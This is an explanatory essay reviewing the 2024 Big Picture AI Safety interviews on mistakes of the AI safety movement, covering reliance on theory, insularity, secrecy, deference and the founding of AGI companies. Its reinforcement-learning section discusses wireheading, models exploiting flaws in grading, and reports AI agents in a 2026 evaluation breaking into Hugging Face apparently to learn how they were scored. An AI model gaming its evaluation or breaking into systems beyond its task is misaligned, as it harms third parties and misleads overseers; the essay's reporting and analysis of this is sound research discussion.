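# "What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?": the Big Picture AI Safety interviews of 2024

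## Who was interviewed, what was asked, and how far the counts can be trusted

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe. Its members worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Many expect that risk to come with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do. Since the early 2000s, researchers, funders, advocates and organisations have formed a movement around this worry. One of its oldest organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. By 2024 the movement also had people in the leading AI companies, universities and the British government.

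On 23 May 2024 Euan McLean published a post titled "What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?". It is the last of three summaries of his interviews with 17 AI safety specialists. The first two cover what human-level AI might look like and how it might go wrong, and what the movement should be trying to achieve. McLean's introduction to the series, *Big Picture AI Safety*, describes the participants, the questions and the limits of the project.

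The posts appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky started in 2009. The mistakes post also appeared on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Much of the AI safety movement's internal argument happens on these two sites. On GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, the mistakes post has 29 comments, while the other two summaries have three in total.

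FAR AI, a non-profit that researches how to make AI systems behave as people intend, funded the project and employed McLean as a communications specialist. It published the three summaries on a single page, *Big Picture AI Safety*, with a short biography of McLean. He has a doctorate in theoretical particle physics, and later worked as a machine learning engineer and as a strategy researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He writes on the EA Forum, as EuanMcLean, that he now runs a network called integral altruism. Two of the 17 interviewees worked at FAR AI, and one of them, chief executive Adam Gleave, gave feedback on early drafts. That is a conflict of interest, though it does not seem to have softened the post much. Gleave supplied one of its harshest lines, that the community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

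### The participants

These were the interviewees' positions when McLean published:

- Five worked at AGI companies: Alex Turner, Neel Nanda and Noah Siegel at Google DeepMind, Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, and Richard Ngo at OpenAI.
- Five worked at research non-profits: Gleave and Adrià Garriga-Alonso at FAR AI, Ben Cottier at Epoch AI (which studies trends in AI), Nora Belrose at EleutherAI, and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research.
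- Three were at universities: David Krueger, a machine learning professor at Cambridge; Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and strategic management at Toronto; and Daniel Filan, a doctoral candidate at the Centre for Human-Compatible AI.
- Ajeya Cotra led grantmaking for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder.
- Holly Elmore ran the American branch of Pause AI, a protest group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI.
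- Jamie Bernardi had co-founded BlueDot Impact and run its AI safety courses.
- Ole Jorgensen had joined the British government's AI Safety Institute after his interview.

McLean interviewed Jorgensen in March 2023 and nobody else until September. Twelve of the 17 interviews took place in January and February 2024, so the results mostly reflect what people thought that winter.

### The questions

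McLean worked from a list of five main questions. He asked each person what the first human-level AI would probably look like, defined as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. The second question was whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and how. For the third, he asked people to imagine that the AI safety community prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and to say what it did. The fourth was which research direction or other activity would reduce the risk most, and whether it could backfire. The fifth was about "any big mistakes the AI safety community has made in the past", and any it was still making.

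The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewer had a fixed list of questions but could rephrase them, follow up or drop a subject. McLean gradually changed the questions as participants gave him feedback. He also asked people to answer from their own worldview and avoid deferring to others. The format suits opinions that nobody has written down, which McLean particularly wanted because he thought many of the field's ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. But it also makes the answers harder to compare, because participants did not always answer the same question. Some told him that his definition of human-level AI was bad and answered a question they preferred.

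He then sorted the complaints into themes himself and counted how many people had raised each.

| Charge against the AI safety movement | Respondents who raised it |
|---|---|
| It relies too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| It is too insular | 8 |
| It communicates badly with the wider world | 6 |
| The AGI companies it helped to create are probably a bad thing | 5 |
| Its members defer too much to a few leading thinkers | 4 |
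| It is too close to the AGI companies | 3 |
| Advocating a pause in AI development is a mistake | 3 (1 favoured a pause) |
| It neglected policy and the public for too long | 3 |

### What a count means

Each number in the table counts the people who thought a complaint important enough to mention, so it is a minimum of how many agreed with it. McLean warns against subtracting it from 17 to get the number who disagreed.

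Of the 17 respondents, three thought that advocating a pause was bad and one was in favour. McLean notes that the subject did not come up in the other 13 interviews, so he did not learn those respondents' views. The number who opposed pause advocacy could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 16, or 18% to 94% of the group.

The rest of the series shows how much a count can depend on the question. Only three people named the neglect of policy and the public as a mistake. But when McLean asked how the movement might prevent a catastrophe, seven of the 17 respondents emphasised regulation of AI development, and two others said they were not enthusiastic about it, according to the FAR AI version. So most of those seven either did not see the past neglect of policy as a big mistake or did not think to mention it.

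The ranking in the table is even less reliable, because it depends on how McLean grouped the complaints into themes, and he says other groupings would have been reasonable. Of the eight people under "too insular", two talked about relations with AI ethicists, two about academia, two about other disciplines and two about jargon. The summary also puts secrecy about research results under this heading. If each of these had its own row, insularity would fall from second place to the bottom. Merging the two rows about the AGI companies would give one criticism made by five to eight people, depending on how many raised both. The messaging row combines opposite complaints, since some respondents found the movement's public voices too extreme, while Krueger thought people were too afraid of dramatic language.

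The table is good evidence that each of these complaints had some support among people who knew the movement well, but poor evidence of which was most widely held. One commenter on the mistakes post agreed with several of the criticisms but wanted the conclusion to make it clearer that readers can't tell from the post which ones were majority views.

### The limits McLean admits

McLean describes his selection of interviewees as "pseudo-random". He picked people for diversity of opinion and background, for seniority, and for how easily he could track them down. Everyone he asked was at least somewhat persuaded that AI poses an existential risk, so the list of mistakes contains complaints from insiders and none from people who reject that premise.

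He considers the absence of MIRI staff the most serious gap in the interviews. Many respondents criticised the institute, and he approached some of its staff, but no one was available. Hubinger defended MIRI, arguing that its theoretical research had been reasonable when there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but his defence is no substitute for the institute's own account. The missing account matters most for the first row of the table, where MIRI's style of work was a main target of criticism.

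McLean also concedes that his questions skewed negative. People asked for big mistakes will look for some, and respondents who thought the movement had done well overall had little occasion to say so. The length of the list therefore doesn't measure how badly the movement has done. McLean himself came away fairly optimistic about its direction.

A larger survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), asked 111 AI experts to rate the same nine statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Everyone saw every statement, so the percentages measure agreement across the whole sample. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Safety researchers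 gave the statement that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks an average of 1.57 out of 5, while academics gave it 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. McLean drew his participants from the side that tends to reject that statement, so his list probably misses criticisms of the movement that the many doubters in the wider field would have made.

Field's survey has its own weaknesses. Only about one in ten people who received the email responded, and those with strong views on AI risk may have been more likely to do so. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people at most, and most of them came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. McLean's sample of insiders is larger. The two methods could also be combined. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 interviews conducted by another researcher, Vael Gates, and then put the resulting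 nine statements to every respondent. McLean's charges could be put to a survey sample in the same way to show which of them are majority views.

### The dispute over the sample

A commenter on the introduction argued that the sample leaned towards people who work at the AGI companies or Open Philanthropy, or who are funded by or close to Open Philanthropy. The commenter considered this group more optimistic than people at MIRI, the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute or the start-up Conjecture. The commenter also thought the list had too many technical researchers, who tend to have more faith in technical solutions and empirical work.

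This is accurate about who paid the interviewees. At least 11 of the 17 worked for the companies, Open Philanthropy or organisations it had funded. Five worked at the companies, Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, and the five at research non-profits all worked for organisations with Open Philanthropy grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists $6.9 million for Epoch AI and $460,000 for FAR AI in 2023 alone, and names Redwood Research among the funder's past grantees. Open Philanthropy also gave EleutherAI $2.6 million over four years for Belrose's work. Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* still lists it as by far the biggest funder in the field, so any sample of established AI safety researchers would probably include many of its grantees.

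It is much less clear that people's funding indicates their views. MIRI and the Center for AI Safety, which the commenter offered as examples of the missing worldview, have also taken Open Philanthropy grants. The commenter later conceded that funding is a "weird metric", since one grantee may get 5% of its budget from Open Philanthropy while another gets nearly all of its budget there and shares an office with the funder. The interviewees in the supposed cluster also disagreed a good deal. Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and worried more about extreme inequality, whereas Hubinger saw deception by AI systems as the main danger to test for.

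The sample's lean probably affects some of the counts. Only three respondents complained that the movement was too close to the AGI companies, and five of those interviewed worked at those companies. If more people from MIRI or Conjecture had been interviewed, that complaint might well have been more common, and complaints about too much theory relatively less common.

Other readers defended McLean. One pointed out that he had explicitly said the sample wasn't meant to be representative. Another questioned whether "representative" means anything here. A sample could be drawn uniformly from everyone who has ever done AI safety work, weighted towards influential people, or weighted by how much the person choosing respects each person's judgement, and these methods would produce very different lists. This commenter thought projects of this kind should use editorial discretion and be open about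 it, and suspected that the complaint came from wanting a particular worldview included. That seems right, but it doesn't solve the practical problem that several respondents criticised a group that was not represented among the interviewees.

### Objections to collecting grievances at all

A handful of the interviewees disliked the project itself, because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories of how their work will have an impact. A commenter on the mistakes post worried instead that it could encourage infighting, arguing that infighting is a major cause of failure in movements and that polarisation is much easier to create than to undo. The commenter compared collecting complaints in this way to asking Alice what Bob does that is stupid, asking Bob the same about Alice, and then telling each of them what the other said. In the commenter's view, it would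 be better to get them to talk to each other and to discuss each criticism carefully and separately, since many of the strategies under attack are more reasonable than they look in a one-paragraph critique.

The worry is partly justified. The summary criticises Yudkowsky, MIRI, Conjecture and Pause AI by name, often in only a sentence or two, and of these only Pause AI had someone among the interviewees. But McLean included dissenting views alongside many of the criticisms, and one long comment under the post addressed them one by one, agreeing with some and rejecting others, which is close to the discussion the critic wanted.

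Another reader guessed that the complaints came from two hostile camps criticizing each other, which would make the fear of infighting more pressing. One camp wants the movement to be less theoretical, less insular and less extreme, and to stop calling for a pause. The other wants more independence, more distance from the AGI companies and more attention to policy. The reader accepted that the two sets of views are compatible in principle, but strongly suspected that some of the complaints were aimed at the people who made others.

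McLean's summary does not name everyone behind each number, so the guess can't be fully tested, but the named cases count against it. Gleave disliked long abstract arguments and thought the movement had been too quick to dismiss AI ethicists, which are both complaints from the first half. He also wanted more voices independent of corporate interests and more willingness to criticise companies, which are complaints from the second. Bernardi thought the old theoretical picture of AGI had not matched how AI was developing. He was also uneasy that a movement with a major voice in policy relied on the judgement of so few people, and he blamed its long neglect of government on a general mistrust of governments. Turner also made complaints from both halves, attacking the abstract arguments and the "hero worship" of the people who made them.

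The guess does fit the interviewees' views on a pause. Elmore was campaigning for one, while others called such advocacy a mistake or worried that her organisation's protests would put people off. But even Elmore complained about insularity, which is in the first half of the list, and suspected that the movement had kept outsiders away on purpose.

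## Too much theory, too few outsiders, too much deference

Nine of the 17 respondents thought the AI safety movement put too much weight on theoretical arguments. They mainly had in mind the Sequences, a long series of blog posts by Yudkowsky, and *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Both came out years before ChatGPT and reason from general principles about how a very intelligent machine would behave.

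### Long arguments and untested steps

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Turner complains that people underestimate the "conjunctive burden" of such arguments, which work only if every one of their many steps is true. If an argument for catastrophe has ten steps, and each is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the whole argument has a probability of 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. At 80% per step, it is about 11%. A reader who finds each step convincing can end up much more confident than that. Turner adds that many of the steps rest on loose analogies and that people did not look for ways to test them, so nobody could tell which were weak.

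This is a good argument against being nearly certain of catastrophe, but a poor one for ignoring the risk. A 35% chance of catastrophe would still be alarming, and the figure covers only one route to disaster when there may be others. Long arguments for optimism lose probability in the same way.

### Does a trained system want its reward?

Turner's main example of a bad step concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The system's actions earn a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Bostrom wrote that these methods typically produce a system that seeks to maximise its reward. If clever enough, such a system might seize control of the scoring mechanism and give itself the maximum score forever, which researchers call wireheading. Bostrom therefore rejected reinforcement learning as a way to make advanced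 AI safe.

Turner called this "nonsense" in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). In his account, reward controls how strongly the training algorithm changes the system after each action, and the system need not want reward or even represent it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led the robot to tidy. If it later learns what the button does, it still decides using computations about rubbish, which give it no reason to press the button. Turner also pointed out that developers had made GPT-4 useful with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. So Bostrom had dismissed what became one of the best available tools for making AI behave well.

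Several readers thought this was unfair to Bostrom, who had different algorithms in mind from the ones Turner analysed. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, searches ahead for the moves that lead to the most reward. The pseudonymous writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* looks for proofs or experiments that could settle this objection.

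More importantly, Turner himself excluded cases where developers deliberately train an AI to be autonomous. When a commenter asked about training a system for a very long time on tasks graded by their outcome, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea. AI companies have since done much more training of roughly this kind, especially on coding tasks that a program can grade. A commenter on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment* worried that more reinforcement learning would make models much more capable without making them much safer, because nobody had solved how to stop systems from exploiting flaws in their grading.

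By 2026 there was evidence that AI agents take an interest in how they are graded. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the independent evaluator METR (August 2026), found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This is uncomfortably close to Bostrom's picture, but it doesn't prove that the agents valued reward for its own sake, since the scoring rules are also useful to an agent that just wants to do well on its assigned task.

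Turner has partly changed his mind too. In 2025 he wrote that he had missed the effect of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. A pretrained model may already have thoughts about getting reward, which reinforcement learning may then strengthen. He still considers this a question for experiments. So Bostrom was wrong to treat reward-seeking as a general property of reinforcement learning, but Turner was also too confident that it was unlikely.

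Some of the old worry still applies, whatever the system's goals are. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's real goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. For example, someone who wants a clean house might reward a robot for vacuuming and end up with one that vacuums all day.

### Where AI's abilities come from

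Bernardi objected to a different premise of the old theory, that AGI would be an agent that reasons its way to general intelligence from first principles, updates its beliefs using the laws of probability and maximises some reward. The systems of early 2024 got their abilities mainly from enormous amounts of human-written text. Bernardi argued that if such a system sought power, it might have learned to do so from people. The older explanation for power-seeking was instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

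If Bernardi is right, we may learn little about real agents from mathematical results about idealised ones. Turner wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions how much these theorems support the case for existential risk.

Bernardi was right about the systems of his time. Even Richard Ngo, who defends theory, accepts in *What just happened?* (2026) that companies have come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But one reader of McLean's post replied that a superintelligent AI would get its power from reasoning and learning better than people do, and would probably need much less data than a language model. The growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 has strengthened this reply. Models still begin with human text, but they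 now learn a good deal from their own attempts at tasks.

Experience with language models has made some researchers more optimistic. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) says its author's estimate of the danger has fallen, mainly because of these models' properties and progress in aligning them, though the author guesses that only 10–20% of the work is done. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Evidence like this couldn't have come from the Sequences or *Superintelligence*, which supports the nine critics.

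### Was theory the best MIRI could do?

Four respondents made the same criticism of research, mostly past research. Two of them thought MIRI had relied too much on idealised models such as AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfect reward-maximising agent that no computer could run. Garriga-Alonso thought that past theory-only projects had not worked well and that current ones wouldn't either.

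Hubinger defended MIRI by saying that it had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. He thought the best work in early 2024 was all empirical, but that experiments had looked much less promising three or four years earlier.

A commenter answered with two examples of experiments that could have been done sooner. Researchers at FAR AI later found ways to beat Go programs that were stronger than any human. The commenter thought researchers could have done this soon after 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero came out, and could also have tried earlier to work out what happens inside specialised models. These examples show that the movement was slow to start experimenting. They are weaker evidence against Hubinger's main claim, because researchers can't learn much from a Go program about whether a general-purpose AI would deceive its developers.

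MIRI's own reasons were different from Hubinger's. In *2018 Update Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the institute wanted to replace muddled ideas about intelligence with clear ones, which he called "deconfusion." He compared this to the way Georg Cantor's work let ordinary students think clearly about infinity, which had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. One of MIRI's results was logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Soares admitted that machine learning researchers had no practical use for it. He also thought that making existing systems more robust would not help much, since an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align. So better models to experiment on would not necessarily have changed MIRI's mind.

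By then MIRI had started to build software to test its intuitions. MIRI's *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) quotes Soares's verdict from December 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". This doesn't clearly support the critics of theory, because the failed programme was more practical than MIRI's earlier work.

Gleave agreed that the movement needed more experiments but warned that it could go too far. Ngo thinks it already has. He worked at OpenAI when McLean interviewed him and now works on agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what an intelligent agent is. He argues that an alignment method for superintelligence has to work in conditions that nobody has seen. Deep scientific theories such as Newton's have held up far beyond the observations they were based on, while engineering fixes come with no such assurance. He concludes that research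 aimed at fundamental understanding is much more reliably beneficial. In *What just happened?* he adds that developers could build AGI from neural networks without understanding intelligence, but researchers could still use such an understanding to align it.

One commenter replied that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any elegant theory would need wildly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo answered that physics and biology also looked hopelessly messy before Newton and Darwin. These examples show that a messy field can produce such a theory, but both are successes, and Ngo accepts that some fields have stayed messy. More awkwardly for Ngo, an early contributor to agent foundations replied that they love the subject but see little connection between it and the AI systems companies are now building. Ngo has a reasonable case for funding some of this work,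 but a much weaker one for expecting results before they are needed.

### Ethicists, academics and social scientists

Eight respondents called the movement too insular. They argued that it had alienated or ignored outsiders whose knowledge, talent or political support it needed. Two of the eight thought it had been too quick to dismiss AI ethicists, who study harms such as racism, sexism and concentration of power. Some people in AI safety dismissed these concerns because they considered extinction infinitely more important. Gleave replied that the two groups often want the same thing in practice. Preventing a language model from saying toxic things is a good test of alignment methods, and both groups want independent audits and safety criteria that a system must meet before release. A commenter who used to agree had since heard that ethicists were uncooperative when alignment researchers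 approached them, but also wondered whether the movement was just bad at politics. The evidence on both sides of this dispute is anecdotal.

The complaint about academia has better support. Much AI safety research appeared only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work. Publishing there is fast, but the work gets less peer review and reaches fewer outside researchers. Turner quotes members of the US Congress who complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from expert criticism. Soares partly excused MIRI by saying that no AI journal or conference wanted papers whose main result was that the authors had become less confused. But a commenter who considered academic machine learning underrated thought that many of the things researchers do to get published, such as backing up theory with experiments, improve the science.

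The gap has narrowed since the interviews. FAR AI held an alignment workshop in December 2025, just before NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and it drew over 300 people, according to *AI in 2025*. The paper by Marklund and colleagues on means and ends is another sign, since it came from researchers at Stanford and an alignment training programme and was published by a mainstream AI association.

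Hadfield argued that ignoring the social sciences had led researchers to misunderstand human values. They often assume there is a set of values that everyone can agree on and an AI could learn. Hadfield sees norms as equilibria, patterns of behaviour that people keep up because of how others behave. For example, many signs requiring masks stayed up after the worst of the COVID pandemic, but everyone knew the rule no longer applied, except perhaps in a hospital. An AI that relied on the signs would get the rule wrong. She wants AI systems to have "normative competence", the ability to work out from observation which rules are in force, and was running experiments to see whether reinforcement learning could produce it.

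A commenter found this plausible but warned that the word "interdisciplinary" attracts a lot of bad research. The commenter also defended the standard practice of representing human values as a single mathematical function as a useful simplification for basic theory. Hadfield's point raises a serious problem for an AI that has to act well in everyday life, but it matters less for preventing an AI from killing everyone, because every society has the same norm against that.

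### Jargon and deliberate exclusion

Two respondents thought terms like "p(doom)", "x-risk" and "HPMOR" put newcomers off and made the movement look like a cult. (HPMOR is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction by Yudkowsky.) Siegel conceded that shorthand speeds up discussion but thought the movement used too much of it. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people need the concept of existential risk and nobody has found a less strange name for it.

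The jargon has caught on more than its critics expected. MIRI reports that Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, opened a 2023 forum on AI by asking attendees for their p(doom). Ngo considers HPMOR a much better recruiting tool than the movement's courtship of prestigious people. But it mostly recruited people who enjoy that kind of writing, which is close to the critics' complaint.

Elmore thought the exclusion was intentional. She recalled people in AI safety lamenting that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were arriving and that the field was less fun than it used to be. A commenter had not seen this, and attributed the movement's attitude to outsiders to something like trauma after the scientific establishment had ignored it for twenty years. Soares's account of MIRI gives Elmore some support. He wrote that it used to require an "extremely close fit" between its research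 taste and that of the people it hired, though he was announcing that it would relax this. He also thought breakthroughs in understanding regularly come from small communities, which is a less snobbish reason for deliberately staying small than the one Elmore describes.

### Secrecy

Cotra complained that some researchers, such as those at MIRI, kept too many of their results secret. They feared that publishing would help developers build more capable AI and would also create hype and attract investment. According to this criticism, secrecy is a sign of poor results, because researchers who hide their work get little feedback from people with other perspectives, and those with impressive results would be more tempted to share them. Gleave considered hype one of the movement's big mistakes, but still thought many groups should be less secretive.

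MIRI could not answer through the interviews, but it had given its reasons in November 2018, when it adopted a policy of keeping most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares argued that nobody could predict whether a better understanding of alignment would also help people build more powerful AI. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but doesn't speed up ordinary calculations, or probability theory, which was central to the development of machine learning. He also reported that researchers avoided whole areas of thought when they had to worry about the consequences of publishing, and thought more freely in closed meetings.

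He expected substantial drawbacks, including less scientific feedback and more difficulty in hiring and raising money. MIRI therefore knowingly accepted the problem with feedback. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the policy in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), if only because others could learn from its consequences.

Soares later judged the resulting research push a failure. We would expect such a failure if Cotra is right, but open research programmes fail too. Secrecy also kept outsiders from seeing most of the work, so they can't tell whether criticism would have saved it. A commenter on McLean's post suspected that MIRI had overrated its own ideas, and had come to believe its insights were powerful enough to be dangerous because its plan required it to reach the frontier of AI with much safer designs.

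MIRI has since changed course, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) names public communication and policy change as its new top priority. The institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements to halt AI development. One staff member dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought research was still MIRI's greater strength and wanted more empirical researchers, much as McLean's respondents did. Commenting on a later EA Forum post by Roko, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

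### Many voices, few sources

Four respondents thought that too many people in the movement adopt the opinions of a few leaders instead of thinking for themselves, so that if the leaders are wrong, nearly everyone is wrong. These leaders include Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who led early work on learning from human feedback at OpenAI. Jorgensen suspected that many people defer without realising it. Filan disliked how often newcomers ask for the community-approved way to do something.

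Deference makes agreement much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an argument is as likely to be sound as not, and ten researchers who are each right 70% of the time all judge it sound. If they judged independently, the odds that it is sound are now about 4,800 to 1. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only 7 to 3. An outsider who hears all ten agree can't easily tell which happened. In the discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one commenter linked to four earlier exchanges and warned readers not to be swayed by the number of links, because they weren't independent evidence.

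Even people who do original work may share their starting assumptions. A commenter on the MIRI strategy update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own approaches to alignment, many of them from similar intellectual backgrounds. The commenter compared them to the physicists of the late 1800s, who spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought light travelled through, because they all assumed absolute rest existed. On this view, MIRI's pessimism could reflect the limits of one set of concepts more than the difficulty of alignment.

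Turner's "hero worship" complaint fits his account of the reward mistake, which he thinks wasted tens of thousands of hours of the field's work. But he also traces the mistake to mainstream reinforcement learning papers, where researchers routinely wrote that the point was to maximise reward. He believed it himself after a doctorate in the subject, so more contact with academia would probably not have corrected it.

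The leaders also disagree with one another, which limits how far a single error can spread. Christiano expected AI to improve more gradually than Yudkowsky did, and Ngo thinks events have proved Christiano right. But Ngo complains that people then took Christiano's successful predictions as evidence for the overall strategy of OpenAI, where he worked, although a good forecast of how AI will develop doesn't prove that a company is right to build it.

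## Did the movement speed up the companies it feared?

Five of the 17 respondents thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist, although all three were founded partly out of concern about AI safety. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Filan says that if people "super concerned about climate change" had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

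The complaint combines four claims:

- Concern about safety helped to create the companies.
- Without them, AGI would arrive later or after less of a race.
- That would be better for the world.
- The movement shares the responsibility.

### The founding of the companies

There is good evidence that concern about safety contributed to DeepMind's founding. Shane Legg, one of its founders, has said that this concern largely motivated him, and he gave talks about the dangers of AGI before the company existed. According to Ngo, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose fund later invested in DeepMind.

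OpenAI's founders also named safety as a main reason for starting it. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they thought it was not careful enough. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic are fierce rivals and lead the field, with Google DeepMind close behind.

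One of Ngo's readers doubts that Altman was sincere and thinks he saw a chance to gain power. Ngo now thinks much the same. Even if they are right, OpenAI benefited from the movement's arguments, recruits and money.

Filan's comparison is weak in one respect, though, because an oil company run by environmentalists would sell the same oil as any other, while a safety-minded AI company could in principle build a safer AI. So we also need to know how much safer these companies have made AI, and how much sooner it will arrive because of them.

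### Was ChatGPT a useful alarm?

Bernardi thought OpenAI might be good for the world overall, because it released its models widely and let people get used to AI. The launch of ChatGPT made AI a mainstream subject and prompted a rush of interest from policymakers. But in *What just happened?* Ngo calls the launch one of the events that most accelerated AI in the field's history, because it drew in many billions of dollars. Investors and policymakers were reacting to the same demonstration, so it would have been hard to get the benefit Bernardi described without also speeding up AI.

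A commenter on Ngo's post questioned whether an early alarm helps, arguing that companies will sooner or later have an incident that politicians can't ignore, like the attack on Hugging Face. If AI had developed more slowly, the incident would have come later, but people would have had about as long to act on it afterwards and more years beforehand to work on the problems that are hard to see. This argument depends on the later alarm being just as clear and the race being no faster by then.

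Another commenter thought the extra years would have been worth little. Google Brain, Facebook and academic researchers would have carried on more slowly, and the people in charge would have cared less about the risk of extinction and might have campaigned against anyone who raised it.

One reader of *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* saw the speed-up as a natural by-product of a community that couldn't help discussing AGI. The reader had heard that people like Altman cite the community's ideas, but thought nobody ever applied them correctly. This is a fair defence of people who only wrote about the danger, but a much weaker one of those who funded the companies or built their models.

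### Ngo's account of the three companies

Ngo worked at DeepMind and then, from 2021 to 2024, at OpenAI. In August 2026 he began publishing a history of the field. He describes the movement's plan as advancing alignment faster than capabilities, and argues that it mostly did the opposite.

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, pushed to make language models much larger. Part of his argument was that safety researchers needed a model capable of "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy internally, while Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, supported it.

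Christiano, Irving and others also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models. They meant it as a first step towards supervising systems too capable for people to check directly. It also made the models much better products. OpenAI's human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because OpenAI trained the small model to please these raters. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations.

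ChatGPT also drew on WebGPT, a system that could look things up on the internet. Several researchers motivated by alignment worked on WebGPT because they thought access to sources would make models more honest. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

DeepMind had paid relatively little attention to language models until Irving moved there from OpenAI and persuaded colleagues that they were falling behind. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, the company's first large language model, and he later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hassabis had not expected RLHF to work, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

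Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning. Ngo suspects that this was insincere, since safety researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the language models. That is weak evidence, because someone could reasonably fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error and still accept a little reinforcement learning on a model that has learned from human text.

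Anthropic's first paper presented a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo objects that capable assistants of this kind did not yet exist, so the researchers were inventing the thing they then had to align. He gives the company credit for not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT.

### Using up the easy progress

People doing any of this work could tell themselves that someone else would do it anyway. Ngo's best argument is that the "someone else" was often another alignment researcher with the same excuse. If OpenAI's safety researchers point to DeepMind's, and DeepMind's point to OpenAI's, each group can be right that stopping alone would change little, even though they could have changed a lot by stopping together.

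Another common justification was the "overhang". If computer chips keep getting cheaper while nobody uses them to train large models, a developer who finally does so could make a sudden and dangerous leap. On this view, it is safer to make the easy improvements early, so that later progress is more gradual.

Ngo replies that people used this argument to defend faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. The last of these expected limits was the supply of chips. But AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and chipmakers are expanding to meet the demand. Many safety researchers also now take seriously the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone, in which case a shortage of chips wouldn't slow progress as expected.

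This part of Ngo's case has held up well. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team studying how to supervise very capable AI, disagreed with much of the post but called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". A commenter who once found those arguments extremely convincing now doubts that a four-year delay would have made later progress much faster.

### The $30 million grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, also got a seat on OpenAI's board. By Ngo's figures, the OpenAI grant was about two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year.

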